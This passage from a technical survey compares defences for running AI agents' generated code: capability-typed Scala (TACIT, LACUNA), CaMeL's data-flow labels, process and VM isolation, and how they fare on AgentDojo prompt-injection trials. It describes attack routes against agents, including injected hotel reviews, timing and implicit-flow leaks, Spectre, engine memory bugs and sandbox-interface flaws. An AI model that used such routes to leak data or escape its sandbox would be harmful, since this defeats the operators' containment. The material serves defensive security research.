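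The attacks weren't optimised against the type system either. The most advanced ones contained ready-made Scala code that read the secret files, which the wrapper is designed to handle. A determined attacker would look for a fault in the compiler or the library instead. The reasoning behind TACIT's types is therefore the strongest ground for trusting it. The trials mainly confirm that the implementation has no obvious holes and that agents can work with it.

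### Can agents work in typed Scala?

Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, using three models and two domains. TACIT did better in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points, although models have seen little Scala with capture sets. On SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 percent with TACIT and 43.3 percent without it, a difference of five issues.

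On τ²-bench, the compiler rejected between 0.32 and 7.93 percent of the agent's programs, depending on the model and domain, and the agent usually fixed the problem in one or two tries. Compiling took less than a second once the software had warmed up.

These results show that typed Scala is practical for such tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of tracking capabilities, because the agents also switched from tool calls to code. Odersky and colleagues credit the gains to clearer data types and useful compiler errors. A comparison with ordinary Scala would show how much the capture checker itself lowers the agents' performance.

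Someone also has to write the typed interfaces. TACIT's reusable part is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and each τ²-bench domain needed a few hundred more, about as much as the tool descriptions they replace.

### The injection that succeeded

AgentDojo is a widely used benchmark that places injected instructions in the data an agent handles. Odersky and colleagues ran TACIT on the benchmark's four standard suites (banking, workspace, Slack and travel) with two models. Across 1,926 trials, one injection succeeded.

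In that trial, the user asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker put a recommendation for another hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews. AgentDojo counted this as a success for the attacker because its test searches the output for the other hotel's name. The owner's policy allowed the agent to show public reviews to the user, so the explanation that the scoring was at fault, not the type system, is convincing.

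The wrapper probably accounts for much of this result. In TACIT's version of the suites, the functions that read emails, bank transactions, web pages and reviews return `Classified` values, so the agent's model doesn't normally see the text that contains the injection. The wrapper also makes some legitimate tasks difficult, such as paying a bill described in a file, because the payment function takes plain text and the agent can't unwrap the details.

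### What the types leave out

Odersky and colleagues list three limits of TACIT. It doesn't make the agent's answers correct. It doesn't stop hidden channels such as timing, so a function inside `map` could reveal one bit of a secret by running longer or shorter. And once a program starts an external command, the types no longer apply to what it does, so approving `node` is as risky here as on a coding agent's command list. The researchers recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox for critical uses.

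Safe mode doesn't restrict the methods of capabilities that the host passes in as parameters, so the library needs as much care as the endowments in a SES compartment. The library's developers can also mark a module `@assumeSafe` by mistake.

Three papers give computer-checked proofs about the underlying type system. *What's in the Box* (2025) proves that capabilities can't escape their scope in a core version of the language. *Classifying Capabilities* (2026) proves the safety of an extension that sorts capabilities by kind, and *System Capybara* (2026) proves that well-typed programs in another extension do only what their capture sets authorise. These proofs cover small model languages, not the Scala compiler, and Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode's guarantees still need to be proved. The official documentation also describes capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable",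 which is a good reason not to make it the only barrier yet.

### LACUNA

TACIT checks a program that an agent submits to a server. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets a program request code at the point where it needs a result. A developer writes `agent[Double]("add up the amounts")`, and when execution reaches that call, a model writes code to produce a number. The compiler checks the code as if the developer had written it there. The code can use only the names in scope at that point, so with capture checking and safe mode turned on, the scope becomes the agent's set of permissions.

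The system accepts or rejects each piece of code as a whole. If a script overwrites `summary.txt` in its first line and has a type error in its last line, the file stays unchanged. In Python, the first line would run before the error appeared. Generated code can also call `agent` again. A function passed to `map` can use a trusted local model to write code after the model has read the private data, and the compiler still requires that code to be pure.

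LACUNA's results are less encouraging about how well models write typed code. On 392 τ²-bench tasks, DeepSeek-V4-flash solved 76.0 percent with LACUNA and 90.0 percent with tool calls. Zhao and colleagues describe this as "on par", but 14 points is a large gap. The compiler rejected 22.4 percent of DeepSeek's programs in the retail domain. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, it rejected 3.2 percent in retail but 89 percent in telecom, where most of the model's turns made no progress. TACIT's low retry rates therefore may not hold for every model and design.

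Eight injections succeeded in 1,898 AgentDojo trials. Zhao and colleagues don't explain each case, but they point out that the protection depends on how narrow a scope the developer provides, and that an attacker can still steer the model into misusing a capability the task needs.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, tracks data while a program runs instead of checking code beforehand. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model extracts information from untrusted text but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan and labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. A policy checks those labels before every tool call.

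For the CSV job, the privileged model would write the script without seeing any rows, so an instruction in `march.csv` couldn't change the script. It could still change a value the script uses, such as an email address read from a cell. The label would show that the address came from an untrusted file, and the policy could block sending the summary there. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but they are closer to tags on data than to references that give code the right to act.

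*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that when a model writes the whole plan first, it has to write code to process a tool's output before seeing any of that output, so every tool description must specify the output's format.

A run-time monitor has access to the actual values, so it can allow an email to one person and block the same email to another. But it observes only the branch of the program that runs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that a program can reveal a secret by *not* changing a variable, and that CaMeL doesn't label the variable in that case. Researchers have known about this class of leak since the 1970s. CaMeL's retry loop also runs outside the monitor, so the success or failure of each attempt can leak a little more information. TACIT avoids the first leak because the compiler checks both branches, and a pure function can't change anything outside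 itself in either.

CaMeL's policies can reduce the number of tasks it completes. Garby and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each and without attacks. Two different models each completed 18 of 48 runs with policies on, but 32 and 34 with policies off. Even with policies off, only five attacks succeeded in 622 completed runs, so CaMeL's division of work between two models provides most of the protection in this test. In about two-thirds of the banking suite's combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that a plan written in advance would never contain. TACIT and the Haskell system of Zhou and colleagues don't fix a plan in advance, so Garby and colleagues argue that those two systems' results depend entirely on the types.

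The published AgentDojo results make a rough comparison possible. The first eight rows give the share of user tasks completed.

| Model and suite | CaMeL | TACIT | LACUNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 63.6% |
| o4-mini-high, banking | 62.5% | 59.0% | 66.0% |
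| o4-mini-high, workspace | 81.4% | 52.9% | 55.5% |
| o4-mini-high, Slack | 68.6% | 47.6% | 49.5% |
| o4-mini-high, travel | 74.3% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Successful attacks, all suites and both models | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Apart from its failure on travel with Gemini, which may have a cause unrelated to security, CaMeL has the clearest advantages, leading by about 20 to 30 points on workspace and Slack with o4-mini-high. Odersky and colleagues describe TACIT's usefulness as comparable to CaMeL's, which is generous for those two suites. All three systems let very few attacks through, so AgentDojo is more useful for comparing which tasks they can complete than how well they would resist a determined attacker.

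The two approaches can also work together. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) suggests moving some of CaMeL's checks to compile time, and Nikolaou and colleagues check CaMeL's plans before they run, for example to make sure an approval comes before the action it covers. Their check treats a loop as if it could stop after any round, so it may block some safe plans. Odersky and colleagues see TACIT's library as the natural place for run-time policies such as audit logs and limits on how often an agent can act. In *ETAS*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) combine the two approaches in one language, whose compiler proves what it can about the order of an agent's actions and leaves a monitor to check the rest.

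## What isolation inside one process leaves open

Compartments, endowments and capture sets control which objects a guest can use. But a guest can also affect things it holds no reference to, such as how long the computer takes to finish its work or how much memory is left for other code. These methods also assume that the JavaScript engine, or Scala's runtime, correctly enforces the rules of the language. Engines have bugs, and even a bug-free one runs on a processor that can leak data.

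### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) defines confinement as constraining a running program so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller. In the paper, a customer calls somebody else's service, which may try to pass the customer's data to its owner. In the CSV job, the host corresponds to the customer, the agent's script to the service, and anyone who has planted an instruction in `march.csv` to the service's owner.

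Lampson assumes that the customer has already prevented all unauthorised access. The service can still do its job badly, or leak data that the customer gave it for the job. Bad work leaves evidence in the form of wrong results, but a leak usually leaves none. He sorts the ways to leak into three kinds of channel:

- *Storage channels* are places that the service can write and another program can read, such as a temporary file. A file lock also counts, because a program can use it to detect that another program has the file open.
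- *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the service's bill, which could encode a few bits or tens of bits.
- *Covert channels* were never meant to carry information. A service could, for example, vary its workload so that another program notices the system slowing down.

Object capabilities deal well with storage channels, because a guest can't write to a file or shared object it can't reach. Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no memory between calls, which the host can arrange by creating a new compartment for each job. The CSV job's legitimate channel is the total, which the host can restrict to about 27 bits. The object-capability model doesn't cover covert channels, because a guest can use one without holding a reference.

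Lampson's remedy for covert channels is *masking*. The caller decides in advance what the channel will show, and the system enforces that decision, if necessary by slowing the program down. The host could hold every result until exactly ten seconds after the script starts, so its running time reveals nothing to whoever receives the summary. An option with less overhead is to limit the channel's capacity and accept a small leak. If an observer can distinguish *n* different running times, each run leaks at most log₂ *n* bits through its duration, or 4 bits for 16 times.

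SES removes the guest's clock, which makes it harder for the guest to receive information through timing. The guest can still send information that way, because the observer can use their own clock. *SES* therefore claims only that locking down the built-in objects prevents "some" covert channels.

### Running out of time and memory

SES can't stop a guest from blocking the host, because the host's code can't interrupt an endless loop running on the same thread.

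isolated-vm does better, because it runs each guest in its own V8 isolate, with separate memory for its objects, and lets the host set limits on time and memory. But according to isolated-vm's documentation, the memory limit is "more of a guideline", and a determined attacker could use two or three times as much before the library stops the script. V8 also can't recover cleanly when it runs out of memory, so a hostile or badly written script can crash the whole process. The documentation therefore recommends running isolates in a different process from anything critical.

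An operating system can enforce such limits from outside. Deno's hosting service uses cgroups, a Linux feature, to cap each process's resources. A separate watchdog program ends isolates that stay above their memory limit or block their thread for too long. For the CSV job, the host could run the script in a child process and kill it after thirty seconds.

### Bugs in the JavaScript engine

The object-capability model depends on the engine to stop programs from creating references from numbers. If a bug lets a program overwrite memory it shouldn't have access to, the program may be able to forge references, and then hardened objects and empty global scopes offer no protection.

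Such bugs are common in attacks on browsers. According to V8's own account of its sandbox, written when Chrome 123 came out, all the Chrome exploits that defenders caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in the process that displays web pages, and 60 percent used a flaw in V8.

Rewriting the engine in a memory-safe language such as Rust would not solve the problem. Modern engines contain *just-in-time* (JIT) compilers, which turn frequently used JavaScript into machine code while the program runs. To make that code fast, the compiler leaves out safety checks that its analysis finds unnecessary. If the analysis is wrong, the machine code can access memory out of bounds, even if the compiler itself contains no memory errors.

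Turning off the JIT compilers removes only part of the risk. The developers of V8, Chrome's engine, attribute roughly half of the bugs found and exploited in it to its compilers. *Mohabi* (Sharma, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5 of the 12 exploits against V8 in 2025 would have worked without the JIT. It also reports that JIT compilation makes JavaScript 3.5 to 7 times faster in SpiderMonkey, Firefox's engine. Losing that speed would badly affect a website, but it would hardly be noticeable in a short agent script, such as one that adds up a column, so turning off the JIT for these scripts is a practical way to avoid many engine bugs.

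Finding these bugs used to take rare expertise. Sharma and colleagues discuss several that Anthropic's Mythos model reported, so a host can no longer assume that whoever wrote a guest program lacks the skill to find them.

### The sandbox inside V8

V8's developers responded by assuming that attackers will sometimes corrupt the engine's memory and trying to limit the damage. The *V8 Sandbox* keeps nearly all of a program's objects in one region of memory, normally one terabyte of address space. Inside that region, V8 stores a memory location as a 40-bit offset from the region's start. Since 2⁴⁰ bytes is one terabyte, no offset can point outside the region, even if an attacker changes it. To refer to something outside the region, an object holds only the number of an entry in a protected table. The sandbox slows typical programs by about 1 percent or less.

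When V8's developers wrote this account, they did not yet consider the sandbox a strong security boundary. Bars, Bernhard and colleagues (2025) tested the sandbox in *Empirical Security Analysis of Software-based Fault Isolation through Controlled Fault Injection* by altering data as trusted code read it from the sandboxed region. They found 19 security bugs that would let an attacker corrupt memory outside the sandbox.

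Even a perfect V8 Sandbox would do little to protect a host that uses SES. The sandbox protects the rest of the process from the memory region that holds JavaScript objects, but that region holds the host's objects as well as the guest's. A guest that exploited an engine bug could tamper with the host's objects without leaving the sandbox.

Sharma and colleagues' system, Mohabi, encloses all of Firefox's engine. It restricts where the engine's machine code can write and jump, and a separate validator checks that the code contains the necessary restrictions, so containment no longer depends on the compilers being correct. Mohabi slows two standard browser benchmarks by 24 to 25 percent. It doesn't restrict what the engine can read, because Firefox already keeps one site's secrets from another's code by running different websites in different processes.

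### Spectre

Browser makers separate websites in this way largely because of Spectre, a class of attacks disclosed in January 2018. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions a program will need next and starts on them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its *caches*, small stores of recently used data. These traces affect how long later operations take. According to *Spectre Attacks* (2018), an attacker can use them to read arbitrary memory from the victim's process. This can happen even if the engine is working as designed.

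Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues (2019), in *Spectre is here to stay*, explain in mathematical terms why a proof about a programming language doesn't rule this out. Let Σ be the set of states a program can be in according to the language's rules, and let Δ be the set of states the machine can be in, including its caches. A function *R* maps machine states to program states, and many machine states can correspond to one program state. Suppose that

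*R*(μ₁) = *R*(μ₂) = σ

A proof about the language deals only with σ, so it doesn't distinguish μ₁ from μ₂. But the next step may run faster from μ₁ than from μ₂, and a program that can measure time can detect the difference. The proofs for Cajita and Scala's capture checking both have this gap.

Mcilroy and colleagues, who worked on V8 at Google, concluded that Spectre and related flaws "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" on current hardware. Making clocks less precise did not solve the problem, because a program can amplify a tiny timing difference until any clock can detect it. Röttger and Janc (2021) quote the V8 team's finding that protection against some variants is "simply infeasible in software".

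Google therefore stopped relying on the language to protect secrets within a process. Chrome has run each website in its own process by default on desktop computers since version 67. *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, from Chrome's open-source project Chromium, tells developers to assume that a web page's code can read everything in its process. A passage quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* extends the warning to any software that runs code from more than one source and tries to "create a security boundary inside a single address space". The warning therefore applies to a host with SES compartments.

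Spectre lets a guest read memory but not change it, so it doesn't give the guest any new references. A guest that has read the host's memory still can't call the host's `readFile`, but it can use any API key it found there.

### Spectre in a production service

Cloudflare Workers runs customers' JavaScript in isolates, and tens of thousands of customers can share one process. In 2021 Cloudflare's researchers could leak 120 bits an hour between isolates. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen describe later attacks on their own test programs on the production system, which leaked up to 12 bits per second with 99 percent accuracy. Once an attacker had found a 40-character (320-bit) key in memory, reading it would take 2 hours and 40 minutes at the older rate and less than half a minute at the newer one.

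Cloudflare Workers already froze its local clocks while a script was computing. The attack still worked because a script with network access can get the time from another machine. Cloudflare has since blocked the attack and found no sign that anyone had used it against customers.

An agent's script that runs for a few seconds and returns one number has little time for such an attack and almost no way to send out what it reads. The risk is much greater for a company that runs long-lived programs for strangers, or for an agent whose scripts have network access.

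### The case for a separate process or machine

V8's *Untrusted code mitigations* advises hosts to run untrusted code in a separate process from any sensitive data, which addresses most of the problems above. If the guest's process contains no keys, an engine bug or a Spectre attack within that process can't expose any. If the guest uses too much time or memory, the operating system can stop it without stopping the host. The protection also doesn't depend on the details of JavaScript, so nobody has to recheck it whenever the language gains a feature, as vm2's maintainers had to do with their sandbox.

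Isolation is stronger when the programs being separated share less. Two isolates share a process, and two ordinary processes share an operating system and often a user account. A container gives a group of processes its own view of files and the network but still shares the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own kernel and shares only the hardware and the software that divides the hardware between virtual machines.

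None of these boundaries is perfect. *Spectre Attacks* warns that speculative execution also violates assumptions behind process separation and containers, so the owner still needs fixes from processor and operating system makers. According to isolated-vm's documentation, users who face skilled attackers should keep their kernel up to date and learn how programs escape from containers.

Like the permission flags of Node.js and Deno, these boundaries give all the code inside them the same access. If a container has the sales files and a network connection, every library in it has both, unless object capabilities divide that access further.

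These boundaries also fail when the interface allows too much. A virtual machine doesn't protect API keys that the owner copies into it. In 2026, reports traced several incidents at AI labs to misconfigured environments. Researchers also reported that year that trusted tools outside a sandbox had acted on files that an agent had written inside it. Under the rule in Lampson's note, if a confined program calls a program that isn't trusted to keep secrets, the called program must be confined too. The rule applies to these tools because leaving a file for another program to act on has much the same effect as calling that program.

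Isolates have also had problems at the interface. Besides the shared functions that let guests run code in the host until 2021, isolated-vm had a critical flaw that became public in August 2026. SecurityWeek's *Critical Isolated-vm Vulnerability Leads to RCE on Host* reports that the flaw affected any host that ran untrusted code and shared even one of the library's reference objects with the guest. The fault was in the library's native code for copying data between isolates, while V8's separation between them still worked. The native code checked a value and then read it again before using it. Facebook's FBJS had the same kind of bug about 17 years earlier.

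### Comparing trusted computing bases

The documentation for GraalVM, a runtime for several programming languages, describes its attack surface for untrusted code as the entire guest virtual machine plus the host functions that the guest can call. The other designs can be described the same way. The table lists what must work correctly in each one, apart from the hardware, and whether the design limits the damage from a bug in the engine or language runtime.

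| Design | What must work correctly | Contains an engine bug? |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | The filter, its parser, the engine, and every assumption about what accepted code can do | No |
| vm2 | The membrane, the code rewriting, Node.js' internal code and the engine | No |
| SES | The `ses` package with its import scan, all code that ran before `lockdown()`, the endowments and the engine | No |
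| TACIT | The Scala compiler, the library, the runtime and any trusted local model | No |
| isolated-vm | The engine, the native code that copies data, and the functions the host shares | Not reliably |
| Separate process or container | The kernel, the permissions, and the host code that answers the guest | Yes |
| Virtual machine | The software that runs it, its virtual devices, and whatever the owner shares with it | Yes |

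The number of items in a row is a poor measure of how much code the row involves. The host's 25 lines for the CSV job count as one item, and so does an engine, though SpiderMonkey alone contains nine systems for executing code. A kernel is also a huge program, so moving to a separate process doesn't make the trusted computing base small. The main advantage of a separate process is that a guest that has broken the engine usually needs a second flaw, in the kernel or the interface, to escape.

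### How projects replaced vm2

When vm2's maintainers discontinued it in 2023, thousands of projects had to decide how much isolation they needed. Hedin, Ahmadpanah and colleagues (2025) studied how those projects responded in *A Roadmap for Server-Side JavaScript Sandboxing*. They searched the histories of 183,149 repositories that GitHub listed as depending on vm2 and found code that used it in 3,127, of which 1,159 had moved away from vm2. They then analysed 70 of the better-known ones.

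| Finding among the 70 projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Had high security needs in a core feature | 19 |
| Chose an option known to be insecure, such as `eval` or `node:vm` | 15 |
| Dropped the feature or ended the project | 10 |
| Adopted a solution based on isolated-vm | 8 |

Fifteen projects chose an insecure option, nearly twice as many as adopted isolated-vm. The researchers' slide adds the comment "no sandboxing needed!" to these 15, so some of them may have run only their own code and never needed vm2's protection. The June 2025 talk doesn't show how many of the 15 also had high security needs, which would be the more useful number.

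The study gives clearer evidence that moving away from vm2 was hard. Cloudify, which connects cloud applications, had let users' code load any module. It moved to isolated-vm, but needed complicated workarounds and lost features. Nango, which connects applications to outside services, first tried a JavaScript interpreter compiled to WebAssembly and then redesigned its system. vm2 had been popular partly because hosts could share almost any object or module with the guest, and safer designs restrict that sharing.

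Hedin and colleagues offer a decision guide based on three questions:

1. Is the code trusted? If so, `node:vm` may be enough.
2. Which modules does the code need? Node.js has an older format, CommonJS, and the newer standard format that uses `import`. SES accepts only modules written to be compatible with it, and isolated-vm has no built-in support for CommonJS.
3. What do the host and guest have to share? isolated-vm works smoothly with data that it can copy, and with functions that accept and return such data. Sharing complicated objects takes a lot of extra code.

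The CSV job suits isolated-vm well because the script needs no modules, and the methods of `sales` and `summary` accept and return only text or lists of text. isolated-vm can't copy objects that contain methods, so the host would share three separate functions instead of two objects. Because those capabilities return only plain data, they are easy to review and easy to move behind a stronger boundary.

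*Fiberglass*, a proposed layer of proxies on top of isolated-vm, is meant for projects that need more sharing. Each side has its own barrier, which represents objects from the other side as local proxies. When a built-in object such as `Array.prototype` would cross, Fiberglass substitutes the receiving side's own version. Only allowlisted modules can cross, and the guest can't modify them.

Fiberglass is a sensible answer to vm2's main weakness because it keeps the host's and guest's objects in separate engine instances. The researchers adapted it for Cloudify and call the extra running time acceptable, though they give no figures in their slides. But read-only modules can still give a guest too much authority, as vm2's did. For example, the researchers want to support `axios`, which sends web requests, so a guest that can call it freely has network access. Fiberglass also passes values through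 isolated-vm's references, so it depends on the kind of native code that failed in August 2026.

### Combining the layers

The CSV job can use a separate process and object capabilities together:

1. The host's main process keeps the API keys, communicates with the model and opens the sales files.
2. It starts a second process in a container with no network connection, no environment variables from the user and no access to the user's folders. The operating system limits its time and memory.
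3. The agent's script runs in the second process. Its `sales` and `summary` objects do nothing except send requests to the main process.
4. The main process checks each request. It returns a file only if the name is on its list, and accepts one total.

The checks have to be in the main process, because a guest that exploited an engine bug could skip them if they were in the second process. When the main process does the checking, such a guest can send any request but still gets only the sales files and one chance to report a number. Its connection to the main process works much like a capability, because it gives access to only a few specific operations.

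SES adds little here if the second process runs only one script and holds nothing of value. It becomes useful when the script needs third-party libraries, because the host can give each library its own compartment and stop a text-formatting package from reading the sales figures. Type checking can enforce similar limits before the script runs. A pattern filter can still catch common mistakes early and give the model a helpful error message.

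Cloudflare combines more layers because it runs code for so many strangers. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that each isolate has its own V8 Sandbox. The company also uses *memory protection keys*, a processor feature that blocks access to memory marked with a different key. About 12 keys are available, so if each isolate gets one at random, the hardware stops 11 of every 12 stray reads between isolates. A blocked read kills the script and alerts Cloudflare's staff, whereas a pattern filter may let an agent try again. Arranging the keys in a fixed rotation stops all such accesses in one common scenario, where the attacker can corrupt data inside a sandbox but can't run machine code. Linux also restricts which files and system functions the whole process can use, and Cloudflare moves suspicious scripts into their own processes.

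Cloudflare puts many isolates in one process because starting a process for each customer would take too much time and memory. A host that runs one agent has less reason to do so. The model usually takes seconds to write a script, so the time to start another process will rarely matter.
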